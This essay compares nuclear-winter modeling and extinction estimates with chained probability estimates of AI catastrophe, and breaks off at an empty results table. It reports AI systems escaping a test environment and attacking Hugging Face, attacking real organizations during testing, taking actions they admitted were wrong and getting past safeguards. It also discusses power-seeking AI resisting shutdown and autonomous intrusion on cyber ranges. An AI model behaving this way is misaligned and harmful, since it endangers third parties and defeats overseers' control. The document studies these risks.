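The well-measured physics therefore supports the claim that a nuclear war could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. Fallout and the loss of medical care would kill more people. But a death toll in the billions depends on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail.

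Even the direct effects are less certain in a real city than on a test range. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) criticized existing models of weapon effects for their limited data and oversimplified physics, and called for three-dimensional models of how blast and heat act among buildings and hills.

### Targets and fuel

The amount of soot depends first on which targets the attackers choose. The United States says it does not intentionally target civilians, but its permissible targets include leaders, command centers and industries that sustain a war, many of which are in cities.

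The National Academies committee found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than exist today, and that some had assumed each side would fire its whole arsenal. The committee thought each side was more likely to use about half. For future modeling, it proposed baseline wars of 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, with a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. In the Rutgers group's largest modeled war, 4,400 weapons hit cities, more than twice the number in the committee's largest baseline. The resulting 150 million tonnes of soot therefore looks like a high-end case, although the committee noted that the number of detonations could be well above or below its baselines.

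Modellers next estimate how much fuel there is to burn, because a dense enough supply can feed a firestorm, in which many fires merge under a single column of rising hot air. Researchers concluded from the mass fires of the Second World War that a firestorm needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square meter, light winds, and half the buildings alight at once over more than a square kilometer. Hamburg, which burned in a firestorm in 1943, had between 120 and 470 kilograms of wood per square meter.

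Nobody has surveyed how much fuel these cities contain. The Rutgers group estimated it from population density, using data from rich countries and halving the result for poorer ones, and got 126 to 945 kilograms per square meter for the 50 main targets in India and Pakistan. The Los Alamos scientists used a suburb of Atlanta, partly because they had data on its buildings and partly because a weapons laboratory did not want to name a foreign city as a target. The Rutgers group calculated that this suburb had only 9 kilograms per square meter, and 1.4 in the area around the explosion. The National Academies committee concluded that researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests and countryside.

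### Firestorms and soot

Robock, Oman and colleagues introduced the scenario that both groups later simulated in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs are used on cities in India and Pakistan. They expected sunlight to heat the smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere, where no rain falls and soot can stay for years. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues reported the Los Alamos simulation in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the fireball and the fires instead of assuming a starting height for the soot. The table compares their study with the Rutgers group's 2014 simulation, using Hess's account of both.

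| | Rutgers group | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fire | Firestorm | Many fires merging, without a firestorm |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height | 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| Time for the soot to fall by 63% | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Effect on climate | Coldest surface temperatures in 1,000 years, with effects for more than two decades | Slight cooling for up to five years |

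The two simulations involve similar amounts of soot, but the groups disagree about how high it rises. In the Los Alamos simulation, rain washed out 78% of the low-lying soot within two months. In the Rutgers group's simulation, 60% to 70% of the soot reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

Reisner and colleagues also ran the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at the height the Rutgers group had assumed, and got similar cooling. The two groups therefore disagree about the fires rather than about how the climate would respond to the soot. But the similar cooling is weak evidence that the climate model is right, because both groups used the same one.

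In 2019 the Rutgers group published a comment arguing that Los Alamos had missed the worst case because the suburb it simulated had too little fuel for a firestorm. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, whereas Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours, and it assumed dry, stable air. In moist air, water condenses in the rising smoke and releases heat, which can push the smoke higher. This process helped smoke from wildfires in British Columbia reach the stratosphere in 2017.

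Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) responded with two new simulations in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*. Four times as much fuel produced only about twice as much soot, and 72 times as much fuel produced about six times as much, because the fires ran short of oxygen. The Los Alamos team accepted that it had not simulated a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in cities built mostly of concrete, where collapsed buildings would smother the flames. It agreed that condensation needed more work, and pointed out that clouds formed by condensation could rain the soot out. It also said that its first study had overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 by treating all the carbon in the burned fuel as soot.

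The new simulations weaken the objection about fuel. They do less to address the other two, because a short simulation in dry air can't show how high smoke would rise over several hours in moist air.

A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, found that the cooling depends on what kind of urban area burns. Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated individual smoke plumes in detail and fed the soot into a global model. The news site ZME Science reported that simulated global temperatures fell by 1 to 1.5°C when the bombs ignited dense urban areas, and changed little or not at all when they ignited suburbs. On this evidence, the dispute is mainly about how much fuel there is to burn, and better surveys of real cities could resolve much of it. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and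 the food system*, writes that current estimates of how well modern cities burn range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed."

Some of the distrust between the groups concerns motives. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in a first-strike strategy, which makes less sense if even a successful first strike would starve the attacker's own country. But where scientists work doesn't show who is right, and Livermore's result for dense cities doesn't fit the pattern well.

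Jehn also raises practical problems on each side. Outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code they would need to repeat the calculations. The studies that predict severe effects come from a small number of researchers. Many of these studies reuse the same few simulations, and adding more papers that start from the same soot estimate does not make that estimate more robust.

### Cooling, crops and hunger

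If millions of tonnes of soot did reach the stratosphere, the groups would expect it to cool the planet. In the Rutgers group's simulations, 5 million tonnes of soot lowers the average temperature over cropland by up to 1.5°C, and 150 million tonnes lowers it by up to 14.8°C. The whole planet was about 5°C cooler in the last ice age than it is now. Eos, a magazine of earth and space science, reported that in the largest simulated war, sunlight at the surface falls by about 75% and rainfall by about 58%.

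Recent wildfires in Canada and Australia provide a partial test of the models. Sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, as the models predict. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war modelled.

The Rutgers group then put the simulated weather into a crop model. World production of the main crops fell by 7% with 5 million tonnes of soot, by up to 50% with 47 million and by about 90% with 150 million. Even a 7% drop would be larger than any since records began in 1961.

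Nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters have only recently begun growing plants under such conditions. The crop model also leaves out killing frosts, ultraviolet damage, and shortages of fertilizer and fuel, all of which would make harvests worse. It also omits adaptations that could reduce famine, such as farmers switching to hardier crops and people eating new foods such as seaweed.

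How many people starve depends on what governments do with the remaining food. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade stops, that people use up stored food in the first year, and that they eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. The trade assumption has an especially large effect. They calculated that halting all food trade in 2010, with no war and no cooling, would have left about 5% of people, some 350 million, without enough to eat. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where eating livestock grain makes up for some of the loss.

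The choice matters just as much in a larger war. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people go without food under the trade ban. If countries instead shared all food equally, and people wasted none and ate all the grain now fed to animals, the same harvest would feed everyone.

Jehn cites a 2024 study which found that continued trade, food aid and rapid adaptation might prevent all of the famine deaths. But countries are unlikely to share food equally after a nuclear war, and other studies project serious disruption of trade even after a small one. Governments restricted exports during the rice crisis of 2007–2008, which was a far milder shock. The true toll probably lies between the extremes, but Jehn knows of no research on what makes either outcome more likely.

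### The National Academies' review and later modeling

Congress ordered the 2025 National Academies report to get an independent review of this whole chain. The committee ran no models of its own, excluded fallout because Congress had not asked about it, and gave no death toll for any of its four war scenarios. Ross notes that it also largely avoided saying which studies were more credible.

The National Academies committee called scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust." It was much less confident in their knowledge of how states would use the weapons, how fires would behave, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Uncertainty also builds up from one step to the next. The committee concluded that this buildup and the lack of data and tested models severely limit how precisely anyone can estimate the outcome of any given war.

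It found data missing at almost every step:

- **Fires:** what cities contain, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, and whether firefighters could still work.
- **Smoke:** how much soot burning cities give off, how high it rises, and how quickly rain removes it.
- **Oceans and ecosystems:** predictions for the ocean come from a single model, and most research on living things deals with slow warming rather than sudden cooling.
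- **Society:** how food systems, health care and trade would react, and how people would behave.

Its main recommendation was a set of projects in which different teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. Climate scientists have long done this for global warming, but according to Jehn, nobody had done it for nuclear winter by February 2026.

Since the report, modeling has mostly explored new consequences rather than resolving the dispute over soot. One 2025 study added the chlorine and bromine that burning cities would release, which earlier estimates had left out. For a war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot, this raised the estimated loss of ozone, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light, from about 25% to about 40%.

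*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to estimate up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century after the smaller war. After a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot, it estimates up to 17,000 fewer, because the soot would block so much sunlight in the early years. Both numbers are far smaller than the famine estimates, and both depend on the disputed amounts of soot. A United Nations scientific panel plans to publish its own assessment in 2027.

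### From famine to extinction

None of these models gives a probability of extinction. Estimating one requires judging how likely a worldwide famine is to kill everyone, and people who have tried have reached very different answers.

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, estimated the yearly chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 6 in a trillion for the period up to 2050. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is about 1.7 million times Grilo's figure.

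Ord's number is an overall judgment, whereas Grilo's comes from a calculation:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use in a given year | 1.31% | Forecasts pooled by the website Metaculus |
| Nuclear use leads to too little food worldwide | 4.22% | A million simulated wars |
| Too little food leads to extinction | 1 in a million | Typical lifespan of a mammal species |
| Product of the three | 5.5 in 10 billion | Multiplication |
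| Yearly chance of extinction from any war | 6.4 in 100 trillion | 111 statistical models of deaths in past wars |
| Final estimate | 5.9 in a trillion | Geometric mean of the two figures above |

In the simulated wars, states used about 350 weapons on average and aimed about a third of them at cities. Grilo counted food as insufficient once soot passed 84 million tonnes. Beyond that point, the world could not give everyone 1,910 calories a day, even if food were shared equally, households wasted none and all animal feed went to people.

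Grilo estimated the soot from each kiloton by blending a low estimate in line with Los Alamos and a high one, 68 times as large, in line with Rutgers. A commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, an EA Forum post that also combined the two groups' results, objected to this kind of blending. The commenter argued that a firestorm either forms and lifts the soot or does not form, so an average describes neither case. The commenter suggested estimating how often firestorms form and weighting the results accordingly.

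The objection is sound, but it explains little of the gap between Grilo and Ord. Even if every nuclear war led to a worldwide food shortage, the probability at the second step would rise only from 4.22% to 100%, a factor of 24. The chance of war explains even less of the gap, since replacing Grilo's 1.31% with 3.6%, the highest yearly chance that the record since 1945 comfortably allows, would less than triple the result.

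Most of the gap between Grilo's and Ord's estimates comes from the step between famine and extinction. Someone who accepts Grilo's first two steps and ignores the figure from past wars can reach Ord's number by raising the probability of this third step from 1 in a million to 1.8%, which multiplies the result by about 18,000. The remaining factor of 93 comes from averaging with the record of past wars, none of which involved a nuclear exchange or a nuclear winter.

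Grilo's reason for the figure of 1 in a million is weak. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in a given year is about 1 in a million. One reader pointed out that this is the rate for a species in ordinary conditions, not one running out of food. Taken literally, the figure implies that a nuclear winter adds nothing to the risk. Grilo replied that humanity would be as vulnerable as an ordinary mammal only if it were starving.

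Luke Oman, one of the scientists behind the 2007 study of regional war, guessed that a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot would have a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. Using Oman's guess as the third step, without the averaging, gives a yearly risk 180 to 1,800 times lower than Ord's.

There are better reasons than mammal lifespans to think that some people would survive. In the Rutgers group's simulations, Australia's combined harvest of the main crops and sea fish is higher than normal in the second year, even with 150 million tonnes of soot. Unequal sharing of food usually makes a famine deadlier, but it makes extinction less likely. If the world produced 1,000 calories per person a day and shared them equally, everyone would slowly starve, but if they were shared unequally, some people would have enough. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review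 of possible causes, also describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly. These arguments suggest that the probability of extinction is small, but they aren't precise enough to show whether it is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

Part of the gap also comes from different definitions. Ord's figure covers both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Grilo estimated only near-term extinction, and guessed that recovery from a collapse would be extremely likely.

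One critic of the calculation agreed that nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but argued that most of the long-term danger is indirect. The critic said a war that wrecked the NATO countries and Russia could leave a dictatorship ruling the world just as advanced AI arrives, or release hidden stocks of biological weapons. Grilo asked for evidence about the weapons, and said there had been little research on how likely a permanent dictatorship would be.

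## Estimating AI catastrophe from chains of argument

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and AI estimates have no established theory comparable to the physics of blast and soot. Researchers who want more than a guess usually list the steps that would all have to happen before a catastrophe. They estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiply these probabilities, as in the formula for extinction from nuclear war. The multiplication is valid even if the steps influence one another, but it adds no information about AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a multiplication of this kind "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate." The result depends entirely on the probabilities researchers choose for the steps.

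### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the best-known chain of this kind. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The underlying worry is that a system that plans toward goals has a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal. If developers got the goals wrong and lost control of such a system, it would resist their attempts to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

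Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. All of them refer to the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
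| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. The third premise is more likely because developers select AI systems for good behavior without directly controlling their goals, but 50 years is a long time to find a solution. For the fourth, smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, but some companies or countries might press ahead anyway. The fifth is well short of certain because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control.

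Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% but did not change the six probabilities in the report.

The 5% is an estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, so it belongs in the most severe category of outcomes, along with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century for nuclear war. It isn't an estimate of the chance that AI kills 10% of humanity, because mass deaths from AI and a permanent loss of human power could each happen without the other.

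### How far the product moves

Small changes to the premises' probabilities make a large difference to the result. If premises 3 and 5 are each 50% instead of 40%, the product rises from 5.1% to 8.0%. If they are each 30%, it falls to 2.9%. Moving both by 20 points instead of 10 gives a range from 1.3% to 11.6%. When Carlsmith used low and high values for all the premises, the results ran from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

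Other people's numbers differ by much more. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess the argument, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects their responses, some from as late as 2023. Five sets of answers, including Carlsmith's own, show the spread. Reviewers could give an overall figure different from the product of their answers.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safe AI much harder | 4. Major damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
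|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall figure in the table is more than 3 million times the lowest. Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree about when powerful AI will be feasible and about whether losing power would be a catastrophe. They disagree mostly about premise 3, where their answers differ by a factor of 750, and premise 5, where they differ by a factor of 190. Knowing exactly how fast AI would progress would therefore have done little to bring their estimates closer.

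Carlsmith's 5% is therefore far from robust. The chain is still useful, because it shows where the disagreement lies.

### Why long chains mislead

A chain of argument can give too low an estimate if its author treats related steps as independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of getting through each of six stages. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was to ignore how the stages were related. A candidate who survives the first stage has shown some strength, so is more likely to survive the next. If Silver had kept 50% for the first stage and raised the other five to 80%, his estimate would have been 16%.

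Carlsmith's premises have the same weakness. Estimating premise 5 means imagining a world where AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, and so where safety methods have failed, warnings have not worked and governments have responded badly. It is hard to imagine that world fully and make the estimate as someone living in it would.

People also hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so adding steps pulls the answer down. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from six steps, or more than 28% from twelve. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong measured record on short-run questions, mostly geopolitical. Multiplying their median answers for the premises gives about 0.2%, but their median answer to the whole question was 1%. Part of that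 fivefold gap may arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products.

Carlsmith tried to check for this by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but this is weak support because he deliberately made the two versions consistent.

A chain also leaves out routes to the same outcome in which one of its premises is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He did not include the risk that people might deliberately use AI to seize power or cause a disaster, which a full estimate of AI risk would have to include.

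Other errors make the figure too high. Several premises may rest on one assumption, and if it is false they fail together. Premises 3, 4 and 5 all make most sense if advanced AI systems have lasting objectives that they pursue across situations. In his review, Garfinkel was wary of relying on the notion of "objectives" at all. A reader who thinks this assumption has a 50% chance of being false, and that there is no danger if it is, would need to halve the product to about 2.6%, unless the original 40% for premise 3 already allows for that doubt.

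Multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't expose a mistake of this kind, because each one looks reasonable to anyone who shares the assumption. Carlsmith acknowledged a related problem, that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He also felt that the whole story was "a very specific way things could go," and that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong.

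### Counting ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They ask what would save humanity, and name four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** very powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
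- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

If these are the only ways to survive, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The paper illustrates the result with several imaginary forecasters. Each percentage below is the chance that a safeguard works, given that the safeguards above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | Pessimist |
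|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that AI destroys humanity | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's final figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their answers on each line differ by only a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues still conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%." They reason that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5%.

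The argument shows that people who expect humanity to survive also need reasons, but it doesn't establish 5% as a minimum. Someone who assigns the same 80% to the plateaus but 95% to alignment or oversight gets 1%, and the calculation doesn't rule that out.

Like Carlsmith's method, this one multiplies the chances that successive protections fail, though it is framed differently. A person who answers 50% to every question gets 6.25% from the four survival stories and 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises. The person's knowledge of AI is the same in both cases, and the estimates differ only because Carlsmith's argument has more steps.

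In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the two methods err in opposite directions. Both lists will be incomplete, so listing ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound on the risk, while listing ways to survive gives an upper bound. Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world where many superhuman AI systems, none of them under human control, prevent each other from taking over. He recommends using both methods and treating the results as a range. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

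This is a sensible check, but the bounds are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Thorstad would not accept the 5% lower bound, because he rejects the numbers that produced it. The two chains also cover different periods and outcomes. Carlsmith's estimate stops in 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. An upper bound for thousands of years also holds for the next few decades, but it may be far too high to be useful.

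### Whether any route to a probability works

Narayanan and Kapoor think no improvement in the method can justify such figures. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that induction, deduction and judgment all fail to justify a probability of extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that induction can't be used to estimate the risk of AI extinction because there is no suitable reference class. They place AI extinction at the far end of a spectrum that starts with coin tosses, where past results are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers an insurer counts. In geopolitics, the right comparison is less clear. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Forecasters have compared AI extinction to animal extinctions,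 the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Forecasters cannot deduce the probability of an AI catastrophe because they have no theory to deduce it from. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds. He can do so because he has worked out what the man is looking for, and the rest of the man's behavior is predictable. AI forecasters have no comparable understanding to work from. Some have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain, and then making assumptions about how many the brain performs. Even if those assumptions were right, they would not show how likely people are to lose control of AI.

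That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers." They read forecasters' explanations from a large 2022 tournament and found speculation rather than quantitative models. They also doubt that anyone can measure forecasting skill on such rare events. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

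Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the risk as "negligible" and argue that restricting AI development would increase it, and Hickman asks by how much. Readers interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently, but two people who give numbers can at least see how far apart their estimates are.

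Hickman also argues that forecasts about unusual events can be informative. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The figure rose to 45% by January 28, 2022, and 70% on February 11, when some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24.

Another of Hickman's examples supports the case for numbers, perhaps unintentionally. She imagines a skeptic who puts AI extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the skeptic raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because an event that someone thought 1% likely can multiply their other probabilities by at most 100, so the new estimate can be no higher than one in 10,000. If the skeptic had said only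 "negligible" and "more worried," nobody could have found the mistake.

These are good reasons to state probabilities, but they don't show that the probabilities are reliable. The Ukraine question had a deadline, visible troop movements and many earlier invasions for comparison. The final figure in an AI chain has none of these. Some premises are closer to the Ukraine case, since forecasters can check within a few years whether AI has reached a given level of ability. Hickman suggests giving less weight to people whom AI progress keeps surprising. That is reasonable for premise 1, but being surprised by AI progress is weaker evidence of poor judgment about premise 5.

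Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy, because a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a justification. They accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, which would include most donors and anyone choosing a career. These people have to choose even if every available estimate is poor, and their choice relies on an implicit probability if they refuse to state one.

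Recent papers propose ways to make expert judgment more disciplined. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each depends on those leading to it. These networks don't require data on past catastrophes, and their inputs can be ranges instead of single numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) proposes starting from experts' probabilities and updating them with results from tests of AI systems.

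Networks can also address one problem with chains, which is that an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore takes all its inputs from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Keeping their answers separate produces 81% and 1%, an average of 41%, while mixing them step by step produces an average of 25%. The method preserves what each expert believes but doesn't determine which expert is right.

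### The same tests for nuclear war

The three tests also apply to the claim that nuclear estimates are firmer. Nuclear war partly passes the first test. Its record of crises and false alarms is an advantage over AI, but a limited one, because analysts disagree about how to interpret it. Hickman cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear use today to predicting a modern US presidential election from only the contests held before 1804. The record is also mainly useful for estimating the risk of nuclear use, since there is no record of either nuclear war or AI causing extinction.

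In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2026) suggests putting both risks in a reference class of cases where leading experts warned that an innovation in their own field might cause human extinction. Apart from AI, Robins finds only one such case, nuclear weapons. Given one case without a disaster, Laplace's rule puts the probability of disaster in the next at one in three, which mostly shows how little a single case can establish.

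Estimates of the chance of nuclear war do no better than AI estimates on the second test. Physicists can predict how far a blast will reach, but they can't predict whether a president will order a launch. Barrett and colleagues had only one case from which to estimate the chance that a leader would launch. If anything, AI has a small advantage here, because researchers can test the same AI system thousands of times but can't rerun the Cuban missile crisis.

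Estimates of the harm a nuclear war would do perform better on the second test than estimates of AI risk, at least for damage from the blast, which has a physical basis. No part of Carlsmith's chain of argument has a comparable one.

Both fields therefore rely on judgment for the steps that matter most, such as whether a crisis leads to nuclear use. The gap between Ord's and Grilo's nuclear estimates is of the same order as the gap between Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's AI estimates. Different definitions explain part of the nuclear gap, and two pairs of estimates are too few to show how much experts disagree in general. But they provide no evidence that nuclear estimates are more robust than AI estimates for the most extreme outcomes.

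Axios reports that Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, called any figure for AI doom a wild guess but also said that it was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." These statements are inconsistent, because comparing two probabilities requires at least a rough idea of both. Anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against AI extinction estimates should also reject nuclear extinction estimates, for much the same reasons. The argument weakens estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons will be used, but it need not rule them out.

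### Which premises events have overtaken

Robins's figures show what the past year has changed for one forecaster. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, estimated the chance that AI would doom humanity from 11 claims that would each make doom less likely if true. Robins later gave the total as 3.38%. By August 2026 it had risen to 17.42%, after changes to three of the inputs:

| Claim | 2025 | 2026 | Reason for the change |
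|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% | Better AI agents; AI breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% | More capable systems took actions that they admitted were wrong |
| People could identify and stop a dangerous AI | 20% | 30% | Smaller incidents came first, and companies and officials responded |

These changes explain little of the rise. They moved the result of the chain only from 37.5% to 42.2%. In 2025 Robins had then cut that result by more than a factor of ten, partly because humanity has always survived and partly because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. With the new inputs and the old cut, the answer would have been about 4%. In 2026 Robins dropped both of those reasons and instead took a weighted average, 60% on the median superforecaster's 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and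 40% on the chain's result:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Robins calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. The result also depends on the averaging method, and applying the same weights to the logarithm of the odds gives about 5%. One person's estimate can therefore change by a factor of three or more without any new evidence about AI, and reporting it to a second decimal place hides this model uncertainty.

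Events have come closest to settling Carlsmith's first premise. In 2021 he gave a 35% chance that AI with the required abilities would not be feasible by 2070, and Garfinkel put that chance at 70%. AI systems now carry out long plans as agents and produce new results in mathematics and computer science, so little of that doubt remains. The second premise is also much better supported now. Carlsmith doubted it mainly because collections of specialized tools might do the work without planning agents, but developers have built the agents and customers use them. Cappelen and colleagues' technical plateau has become less plausible for the same reasons, at least over the next few decades.

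The evidence on premise 4 is mixed. Robins cites an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The known incidents have done far less than $1 trillion of damage. They have also produced the kind of response Carlsmith hoped for, including a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help slow the pace of development. Nobody knows whether such a response will be enough. Premise 5 remains unsettled. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Premise 6 is largely a question of values, and no event before the outcome itself could settle it.

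Raising the probabilities of the first two premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged takes Carlsmith's product from 5.1% to 9.9%. The same change takes Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 1.7% and leaves Thorstad's at about one in 700,000. But the later probabilities should change too. Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of 40% partly because researchers would have 50 years to learn how to build safe systems, and they will have much less time if powerful AI arrives decades earlier. How much to raise that probability depends largely on how AI systems behave when they have a chance to deceive people or gain power.

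## What tests of existing AI systems add to the evidence

Researchers can now observe some of that behavior directly, so AI risk estimates no longer rest only on arguments about systems nobody has built. In 2026, AI companies and a British government laboratory published tests of working systems. Several systems also attacked real people and organizations while their operators were testing them.

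The kind of loss of control Carlsmith describes requires AI systems that can do great harm, pursue aims their developers did not intend and get past safeguards. If people use AI to cause mass death, they supply the harmful aim themselves. For a loss of control to be catastrophic, the failure must also grow to a catastrophic scale. There is now strong direct evidence of dangerous capability, at least in hacking, and some direct evidence that systems act against their developers' intentions and that safeguards miss it. The claim that such a failure could become a catastrophe still rests on argument.

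### Breaking into a hardened network

Hacking tests provide the clearest evidence of capability, because an attack either succeeds or fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

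That range imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, in which AISI had not planted any way in. The institute spent five months on it, with help from a security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Each OpenAI model started with a connection to the network but no login for the company's systems. It had to take control of the Windows computers in the research division. AISI told it that goal and gave it no other help.

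| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
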